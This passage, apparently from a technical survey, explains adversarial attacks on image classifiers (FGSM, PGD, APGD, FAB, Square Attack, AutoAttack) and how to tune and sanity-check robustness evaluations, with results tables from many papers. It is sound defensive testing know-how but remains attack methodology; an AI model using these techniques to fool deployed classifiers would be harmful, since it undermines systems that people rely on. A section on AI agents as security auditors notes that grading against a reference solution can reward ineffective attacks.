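| Original labels | 95.3% |
| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Wrong class fixed by the original class | 43.7% |

Guessing would score 10%. The 43.7% result is more striking because the visible content of each image in that training set consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network must have learned something useful from the perturbations. If separately trained models learn the same fragile features, that would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

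Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes, and recent work suggests some exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether they reacted to images that fooled the original. If the copies hardly react, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of one set of weights, which they call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, while those at larger budgets mostly changed features that the copies also used.

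Crawford and colleagues repeated another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had filtered a training set to keep mainly robust features and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust model. Crawford's team measured only 2.0% robust accuracy for such a model at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the filtered images still contained fragile features.

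These explanations are partly compatible. Near-linearity explains why a single step succeeds, and shared fragile features explain much of the transfer between models. The distinction matters most to testers after retraining, when an image that fooled the old model at a small perturbation budget may no longer fool the new one simply because the weights are different. The team should therefore rerun the attack on the new model instead of reusing saved images.

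### Models that resist FGSM and fail stronger attacks

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on images generated by the one-step, least-likely-class attack. The classifier had about 77% accuracy on clean images and almost the same under that attack. A version of the attack that takes many small steps still defeated it.

| Budget ε | Accuracy under the one-step attack | Accuracy under the many-step attack |
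|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 73.5% | 29.1% |
| 4/255 | 74.0% | 7.5% |
| 8/255 | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 73.9% | 1.5% |

Tramèr and colleagues explain how this can happen in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss. Training against one-step attacks can produce a model whose loss no longer fits that approximation, so the single step goes in a poor direction even though other small changes to the input would still fool the model.

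A classifier trained with ordinary FGSM, which uses the correct label, was more accurate on attacked images (86.2% to 88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%). Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable pattern of changes, and they believe that the model learned to identify the label from the pattern. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that did not depend on the correct label. For testing with FGSM, they recommend using the model's predicted label instead of the correct one.

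*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes that explanation because its experiments showed the effect even without the correct labels. It argues that one-step training can make the loss function so curved that a step along the clean image's gradient lowers the loss and helps the model. With either explanation, higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a sign that the attack is faulty.

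A model can also lose its robustness suddenly during training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, call this catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a reasonably robust model starts to fit the FGSM examples too closely, and its accuracy under the many-step PGD attack drops to zero. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of FGSM at ε = 8/255:

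| Starting point and step size in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original image, 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point within the budget, 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point within the budget, 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point within the budget, 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since the two networks that failed completely did about as well on clean images as the others. To catch it with little extra computation, Wong and colleagues suggest running a five-step PGD attack on one small batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopping training if accuracy under the attack suddenly drops.

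One suspected reason that plain FGSM fails in training is that it changes each pixel value by exactly +ε, −ε or 0, so the network never sees anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that variety in these changes was not the crucial factor. It argues that a random start helps by shortening the average change, which keeps it closer to the region where the straight-line approximation works. It also reports that a random start does not prevent the collapse at larger budgets. In the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Several later methods do better, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), they still don't adequately explain the mechanism.

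### Checking the test pipeline

FGSM can leave many of a model's answers unchanged even when the model has no defence. Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The sixteenfold larger budget hardly helped the attack, while the many-step, least-likely-class attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. Passing an FGSM test is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although failing one proves that the model has a weakness within the budget.

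FGSM is most useful today for checking that the test code works. A tester can run it on an undefended model at a conventional budget and compare the result with random noise of the same size. Accuracy should drop sharply under FGSM and much less under the noise. If both results stay close to clean accuracy, the likely cause is a mistake in the code, such as a budget in the wrong units, a reversed sign or a gradient that never reaches the pixels. With ε = 0, accuracy under attack should exactly match clean accuracy. These checks take minutes and can save a team from running a long PGD test with a broken attack.

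FGSM can also be useful for transfer attacks. In the 2016 tests by Kurakin and colleagues, 47% to 59% of the FGSM images that fooled one ImageNet model also fooled another at ε = 16/255. For the many-step, least-likely-class attack, the figure was 9% to 15%.

### AI agents as security auditors

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) used FGSM in a test of whether AI agents can carry out security audits on their own. The study gave each agent a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions with pseudocode but no working code. The agent could use up to 40 commands to write and run the tests and submit a report. The clinical models either classified breast tumours or predicted deaths in intensive care.

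The report had to include a security score out of 100. Resistance to FGSM made up 35% of the score, and resistance to membership inference (working out whose records were in the training data) made up 25%. The accuracy of the model's stated probabilities and the distance to its decision boundary counted for 20% each. Three AI models each attempted six audits three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each earned full marks in all 18 runs, for totals of about $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o, an older model, earned full marks in 11 of 18 runs and cost $27. Most of its failed runs ended before it had written a report.

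Perfect scores in the FGSM part of the audit hide a weakness in the test. Four of the six clinical models were built from decision trees, which have no usable gradients, so the instructions told the agent to train a logistic regression model as a substitute and use its gradients. This makes the test a transfer attack for those four models. The FGSM score is one minus the drop in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An undefended logistic regression model for breast tumours scored 0.004, while the tree models trained on FGSM examples scored 1.000 on both datasets.

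Eniolade acknowledges that a perfect score could mean either that the tree models resist the attack or that the substitute's gradients pointed in useless directions. The second explanation could change the audit's verdict. The defended breast-tumour model scored 90.41 overall, above the threshold of 80 for use in production. If a better attack halved its FGSM score, the total would fall to 72.9 and the verdict to "conditional". An agent can earn full marks with an attack that doesn't work, because the grading compares its numbers with a reference solution that uses the same kind of substitute.

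## Projected gradient descent as the main test

Projected gradient descent (PGD) splits FGSM's one large step into many small ones. It recomputes the input gradient after each step, so it can change direction where the loss curves. If a step exceeds the perturbation budget, PGD moves the image back within it. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, call it one of the most widely used attacks. PGD is usually a much harder test than FGSM, but it has more settings, and bad ones can make it weaker than FGSM.

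### The algorithm

One step of PGD with an L∞ budget is

δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y))),

where α is the step size and P is the projection, which replaces a change outside the budget with the nearest allowed one. The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name. It comes from a standard optimisation method that minimises a function, in this case the negative of the loss.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, set out the whole procedure, which in plain words runs as follows:

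1. Store the original image as the best point so far.
2. Pick a random starting point within the budget.
3. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Project the total change back onto the budget.
6. Clip any pixel value below 0 or above 1.
7. Run the model on the result, and store it if it is better for the attacker than the stored point.
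8. Repeat lines 3 to 7 until the attack has taken K steps.
9. Return to line 2 for a new random start, until the attack has made R runs.
10. Report the stored point.

This takes up to K × R gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. A tester who only wants to know whether the model fails can stop at the first error. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries always ran every step, even after the model had made an error.

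The projection depends on the norm. For L∞ it treats each value separately and cuts it off at the limit:

δᵢ ← max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ)).

For L2 it keeps the direction of the change and shortens it if it is too long:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂).

If the change is (0.12, 0.09) and the budget is 0.1, the L∞ projection gives (0.1, 0.09). The L2 length of the change is 0.15, so the L2 projection multiplies both values by two thirds and gives (0.08, 0.06). An L2 attack usually also replaces the sign in line 4 with the gradient divided by its length, so that each step has length α.

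Clipping to the pixel range never makes a change larger, because the original image is already inside that range. The clipped image may still contain brightness values that an 8-bit file can't hold. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* rounds these values to the nearest level and counts an attack as successful only if the rounded image fools the model.

### A case where FGSM fails and PGD succeeds

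Suppose a model has only two inputs, and the correct class leads its rival by the margin

0.05 − δ₁ + 12δ₁² − 0.4δ₂.

A negative margin is an error, and the L∞ budget is ε = 0.1. At the original point, increasing either input lowers the margin, so FGSM moves both by the full budget to (0.1, 0.1). The margin there is 0.05 − 0.1 + 0.12 − 0.04 = +0.03. The attack fails because FGSM moves too far in δ₁, to a point where the squared term is larger than the linear one.

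PGD takes steps of α = 0.025, starting from zero so that the numbers are easy to follow.

| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.1 | −0.0075 |

The slope of the margin in δ₁ is −1 + 24δ₁, which changes sign at about 0.042. PGD therefore increases δ₁ until it passes that value, then decreases it. Meanwhile δ₂ keeps growing, and the model makes an error at step 4.

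Step 5 would take δ₂ to 0.125, so the projection cuts it back to 0.1. The same step moves δ₁ past its best value again, and the margin rises from −0.01 to −0.0075. The model still misclassifies the image, but in a closer case the last step could have made the classification correct again. Line 7 of the algorithm stores the best point found, so a later step can't lose a successful attack.

### From the basic iterative method to PGD

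Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the many-step attack as the "basic iterative method" in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It started from the clean image, moved each pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 per step, and clipped the result to the budget ε. With ε measured in brightness levels, the attack ran for the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, so a budget of 8 meant ten steps. They chose this rule by judgement, to let the attack reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable.

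Kurakin and colleagues compared the basic iterative method with FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The iterative method made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often at budgets below 48. FGSM fooled it more often only at larger budgets, where the noise also made the images hard for people to recognize. The iterative method was still weak by current standards. In a larger study the same year, Kurakin and colleagues found that an undefended classifier kept 26.4% accuracy against it at ε = 8/255. Doldo and colleagues report that PGD can often reduce the accuracy of undefended models to nearly zero. They also report that, on one ImageNet network, PGD needed only three steps to cause an error on the median image at ε = 4/255.

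Mądry and colleagues recognised the method as a form of PGD and began it from random points instead of the clean image. They also wrote attack and defence as one problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is adversarial training. The next table shows the accuracy of the paper's adversarially trained MNIST network under attack at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy on clean images was 98.8%. The last two columns show transfer attacks.

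| Attack on the MNIST network | White-box | From a separately trained copy | From a different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | 95.7% | – |
| PGD with margin loss, 40 steps | 94.0% | 97.0% | – |

On CIFAR-10 the budget was 8/255 and clean accuracy was 87.3%.

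| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | White-box | From a separately trained copy | From a copy without adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – | – |
| PGD with margin loss, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | – |

An FGSM test would have overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by at least ten points. The error can be far larger for a network trained on one-step attacks, as it was for the ImageNet classifier in the previous section.

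The transfer results depend heavily on the substitute network used to create the images. PGD images from a copy with the same adversarial training cut accuracy to 64.2%, but those from a copy trained normally left it at 86.0%, about one point below clean accuracy. A tester with only the normally trained copy could easily have concluded that the network was almost immune.

PGD transferred better than FGSM between two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, leaving the second network with 6.6% accuracy, compared with 32.9% for FGSM. But on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues had found that FGSM transferred better than both of their many-step attacks. A tester who relies on transfer should therefore try both one-step and many-step attacks.

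### Step size

K steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most K × α. A value that starts ε below the original must move 2ε to reach the other edge of the budget. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses what it calls the conventional choice, α = 2.5ε/K, which allows a total movement of 2.5ε. With ten steps, α is ε/4, the step size in the worked example.

If the steps are too small, PGD never uses the full budget. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, had seen PGD do less damage than FGSM to a small neural network that detects network intrusions. They varied α while keeping ten steps, and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3. Under FGSM, the average accuracy was 0.713.

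| Step size α | Farthest reach of ten steps | Average accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.679 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.674 |

PGD overtook FGSM only once its steps could add up to the largest perturbation budget. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to how they scaled their data, but the arithmetic in the middle column is enough to explain the result and would apply equally to images. They recommend a step size of α = ε/K, which reaches the edge of the budget from the clean point only if the gradient's sign never changes, so the conventional α = 2.5ε/K is safer.

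Steps can also be too large. In the worked example, α = 0.1 takes PGD to the FGSM point at (0.1, 0.1), then to (0, 0.1), then back. The model classifies both points correctly, with margins of 0.03 and 0.01, so PGD alternates between them and never reaches the misclassified input that lies between them.

A plot of the loss at each step shows whether the step size is wrong. The loss is still climbing when the attack ends if the steps are too small, and jumps up and down instead of levelling off if they are too large. A PGD score that is no lower than the FGSM score is another warning sign.

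Gowal and colleagues found that a fixed step of about ε/10 was never the best setting for any dataset or model they had tested in the previous year. They prefer to start with large steps, then cut the step size tenfold halfway through and again three quarters of the way through. They also usually replace the gradient's sign with Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs PGD with two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, adds the FGSM point, and keeps whichever result lowers the margin most, so the combined attack is never weaker than FGSM.

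### Number of steps

If doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, the attack has not run long enough. The accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell by 4.2 points between 7 and 20 steps. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had 57.2% accuracy under 100 steps, 0.2 points less than under the study's standard attack.

Doldo and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps against twelve defended models, and for every model the median successful attack took two or three steps. But some images took far more, and a tester can't tell in advance which ones will. For this reason researchers have long recommended at least 1,000 steps, which takes a lot of computation. Attacking one of the ImageNet models took 29.1 million gradient computations, nearly all on images where the attack never succeeded.

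Much of that work is avoidable. PGD with a fixed step size and no further randomness always makes the same move from the same point, so if it returns to an earlier point, it will repeat the same cycle forever. In the worked example, PGD alternates between (0.05, 0.1) and (0.025, 0.1) after step 4. Doldo and colleagues record a short fingerprint of every point and stop when one recurs. On the ImageNet model, this cut the computation to 2.7 million gradients and gave the same robust accuracy, 58.15%. The largest saving among the twelve models was 96%, but two CIFAR-100 models saved under 2% because most of their images had not entered a cycle within 1,000 steps.

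### Restarts

A run can end at a poor local maximum, and a new starting point may lead to a better one. If a single random run succeeds with probability p, then R independent runs succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. For an image with p = 5%, 20 runs have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Adding 20 restarts to 40-step PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network by 2.8 points. An outside evaluator attacked the pre-trained CIFAR-10 model with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images, which reduced its accuracy to 52.9%. Doldo and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they divided 500 steps among several starts, with restarts lowering accuracy by at most 0.34 points across seven CIFAR models. The two results are compatible because the outside evaluator used 200 times as many steps per image.

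Comparing models may take fewer restarts than measuring any one of them. *Margin-Drop Coordinates* ranked 20 models on a measure based on ten-step PGD, and the rankings from one restart and from five had a correlation above 0.97. To make a claim about a particular model's worst case, the tester should add restarts until accuracy stops falling. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning everything else with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

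### Cross-entropy or the margin loss

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss. The main alternative is the margin loss that Carlini and Wagner proposed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It works on the class scores before the softmax, written Z. For a targeted attack on class t, the attacker minimises

max( largest Z of any other class − Z of class t, −κ ).

Suppose the scores are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for ship, the target class. The loss is 5 − 1 = 4, and it reaches zero when the ship score equals the highest score among the other classes. The constant κ sets how far the ship score must exceed that score before the attack stops trying to increase the gap. With κ = 0, the smallest gap is enough, while larger values produce errors with higher confidence. The untargeted version reduces the correct class's score relative to the highest score among the other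 classes, and this difference is the margin in the worked example.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST. With projected gradient descent and randomly chosen target classes, attacks using cross-entropy changed the image by an average L2 distance of 4.11, compared with 3.41 for the margin loss. Cross-entropy's gradient averaged about one millionth near the clean image and grew to about one half near the adversarial example. Their attack balanced the loss against the size of the change, so no single weighting suited both the clean image and the adversarial example.

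PGD with signs ignores the gradient's size, so small gradients stop it only in extreme cases. If the correct class's score is roughly 100 higher than every other class's, the other classes' probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, so its sign is also zero and PGD stays at its starting point. This is one form of gradient masking, in which the gradients are useless although adversarial examples still exist. The margin loss avoids this problem because it doesn't use the softmax.

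On models without this problem, the choice of loss matters less. Gowal and colleagues found the two losses about equally good for most models, with the margin loss sometimes slightly ahead. On Mądry's networks, cross-entropy did slightly better. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) argues for switching between objectives instead of relying on one. Running both losses is a precaution that takes little compute. A large gap between their scores means at least one attack is failing for a reason other than the model's robustness.

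### Is PGD the strongest attack that gradients allow?

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They conjectured that no such attack would find significantly better local maxima of the loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all other first-order attacks too.

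For their main evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They compared this with ordinary training, which also seems to have many solutions of similar quality. They accepted that isolated, much higher maxima could exist, but thought gradient methods would be unlikely to find them.

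Runs that end with similar losses can still produce different labels. With two classes, the prediction flips when the loss passes 0.693. Runs that end at 0.68 and 0.70 look almost identical on a histogram, but only the second causes a misclassification. The MNIST table shows this effect on a whole test set, where 20 restarts found errors on images that the model had classified correctly after a single run.

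The conjecture has held up fairly well on the models that Mądry's group published as a public challenge. By 2019 Gowal and colleagues had reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to 88.36% and the CIFAR-10 model's to 44.03%, not far below the original 89.3% and 45.8%. They used a version of PGD that attacks each wrong class separately. Well-tuned ordinary PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST slightly further, to 88.21%. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD came within one point of a stronger suite of attacks on all but one of their ImageNet models. The gaps were up to three points on CIFAR-10 and seven on CIFAR-100.

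Attacking each class separately can help even when the model is linear. Gowal and colleagues generated random linear classifiers with three classes and ran PGD from two starting points on each. PGD found an error in only 96.16% of the cases where one existed. PGD on the margin loss moves toward whichever wrong class is closest at the starting point, and the budget may be too small to reach that class but large enough to reach the other.

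Exact methods give a stricter check. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned small networks into systems of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables. Given enough time, a solver can then either find an adversarial example for an image or prove that none exists. They did this for every MNIST test image on networks of one design, trained for each perturbation budget with a method other than PGD.

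| Budget ε | Error rate found by PGD | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed few errors at small budgets but about a fifth of all errors at the largest. It was most likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. On a small network trained with PGD, the attack gave an error rate of 9.03% at ε = 0.1, while the true rate was 9.74%.

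Two other studies found the same weakness. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed to change the label of a handwritten 8, but an exact solver found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a 2. The attack in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that needs more computation. It found adversarial examples for 30% of the MNIST images on which PGD had failed.

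These solver results do not refute the conjecture, because the solvers use more than gradients. They still matter to a tester, because an adversarial example that PGD misses is still a failure within the perturbation budget.

### What the path of an attack adds

A PGD run produces a series of images, but most tests keep only the final result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) examined whether the intermediate steps reveal anything more about a model's robustness. It used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and three versions of one small network, one trained normally and two trained adversarially at different budgets. It measured accuracy under 20-step PGD with a step size of ε/4 and three restarts.

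| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then recorded every step of a single run at ε = 0.1 for 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points, so Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness.

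That comparison mixes two budgets. The curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so similar curves are to be expected. The study's finding about gradient direction is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the mismatch. At the first step, successive gradients were well aligned in the ε = 0.1 network (an average cosine similarity of 0.758, where 1 means the same direction) and poorly aligned in the other (0.198). Two networks that are nearly equally robust at that budget can therefore differ widely in how well their gradients align from one attack step to the next.

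Durgule favours a third measure, the number of steps before the label first changes, and reports that it separates the three networks clearly. It certainly separates the ordinary network from the other two, since the ordinary network usually failed at the first step. Judging by the accuracy table, about 85% and 89% of the images the other two classified correctly survive at ε = 0.1, so their final outcomes can't differ by much. Durgule also acknowledges that the study covers only one dataset and one small network.

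The recorded paths are more useful for checking the attack than for evaluating the model. In Durgule's runs, the loss levelled off before step 20, which suggests that more steps from the same starting points would have added little. There could still be a higher maximum elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

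## Standard attack suites for comparing models

A PGD score depends on the step size, the number of steps, the restarts and the loss. Research groups used to choose these settings themselves to test their own defences, so a gap between two published scores could come from the models or from the attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model, and the user supplies only the model, the images and the perturbation budget. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard.

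### How much the step size alone can change a score

Croce and Hein ran PGD on dozens of published defences with various step sizes, always using 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under attacks that use the cross-entropy loss at ε = 8/255. The last column is for APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically.

| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | APGD |
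|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |

The largest step size made the attack strongest against the first two defences and weakest against the other two. A group that used steps of ε/10 for everything would have overestimated the feature-scattering model's robustness by at least ten points while measuring Mądry's model quite accurately. More steps don't reliably fix a bad step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so an attack with 1,000 steps is not necessarily strong.

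### APGD and its automatic step size

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole budget in one move, and halves them when progress stalls. It checks its progress at set fractions p of the run:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

AutoAttack gives each run 100 steps, which puts the checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

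- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point it has found. A run that bounces between two points raises the loss on only half of its steps, so it fails the 75% test. The long first stretch lets the attack explore the allowed perturbations with large steps, and the later checkpoints, which are closer together, let it refine the best point. APGD also uses momentum, adding 25% of the previous move to 75% of the new one.

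With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six hand-set versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. The average improvement was small, with APGD leaving the models at 54.00% accuracy, compared with 54.84% for the most consistent hand-set version. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require a search for a step size. On most of the models where it lost, such as the feature-scattering model, steps of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely is less useful than jumping around.

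### The DLR loss

AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then with a loss designed for very confident models, on which the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. That gradient is

∇CE = the sum, over every wrong class i, of pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y),

where z is a class's score before the softmax, p is its probability and y is the correct class. If every wrong class has a probability of zero, the whole sum is zero.

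The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids probabilities altogether ("logits" is another name for the scores before the softmax):

DLR = −(z_y − largest z of any other class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For a correctly classified image the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It reaches 0 when the correct class ties with a rival, and it is positive only when the model is wrong.

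Suppose a model gives four classes the scores below, with the correct class first, and a second model is identical except that it multiplies every score by ten. Both models always choose the same label, so the same adversarial examples fool both.

| | Original model | Scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 15, 3, 1, −1 | 150, 30, 10, −10 |
| Total probability of the wrong classes | 0.000007 | about 8 × 10⁻⁵³ |
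| Cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Tiny, but its sign is usable | Exactly zero |
| DLR loss | −12/14 = −0.86 | −120/140 = −0.86 |

The DLR loss is the same for both models at every image, so its gradient is the same too.

Cross-entropy fails in this way on real defences. One CIFAR-10 model, trained by controlling its "neural level sets", had 81.30% clean accuracy and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under APGD with the DLR loss and chosen target classes. Croce and Hein also showed that dividing this model's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

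AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards a chosen class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator has to change because, for a target ranked third, the numerator and denominator would otherwise be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 however the pixels changed. As written, the two DLR formulas need at least three and four classes respectively, so neither works for a two-class model such as a spam filter.

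The targeted DLR attack makes one run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class, but on ImageNet it leaves out 990 of the 999. Using targets made a large difference on some models. One CIFAR-10 defence had 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted DLR attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

### FAB and Square Attack

The other two attacks work differently from PGD, so they can succeed where it fails. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB). It searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD searches for the highest loss within the budget.

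At each iteration, FAB treats the decision boundary between the correct class and a rival as flat. It estimates the L∞ distance to that boundary by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the sum of the absolute entries of the difference between the scores' gradients. If the gap is 2 and the sum is 100, the boundary is about 0.02 away, which is within a budget of 8/255 (0.031). Multiplying the model's scores by ten multiplies both the gap and the sum by ten, so the estimated distance stays the same.

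FAB then moves just past the estimated boundary, favouring a point that is also close to the original image. If the label changes, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so the successful changes gradually get smaller. AutoAttack counts the attack as successful if the smallest of these changes is within ε. Like the DLR attack, AutoAttack's version of FAB targets nine classes one at a time, because computing gradients for every class at once takes too much memory and time on datasets with many classes.

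Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), uses only the model's class scores and no gradients. The L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, adding +ε or −ε at random to each colour channel of each stripe.
2. Pick a random square and, for each colour channel, set the change across the whole square to either +ε or −ε.
3. Keep the new square if it lowers the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and discard it otherwise.
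4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

AutoAttack runs Square Attack with a limit of 5,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the squares start 29 pixels wide, almost the full width of the image, and are 4 pixels wide after 4,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes as the starting perturbation because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. They used changes of exactly ±ε because successful L∞ perturbations usually have that size at nearly every pixel.

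### Combining the four results

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. It runs the attacks in order and drops each image once an attack succeeds, which saves computation. An image that survives all four has gone through 1,900 iterations across the three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

The combined accuracy cannot be higher than the lowest individual result, and it is lower whenever another attack succeeds on an image that the strongest one missed. The next table gives the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences under each attack. The budget is 8/255 for the first and last rows and an almost identical 0.031 for the others.

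| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

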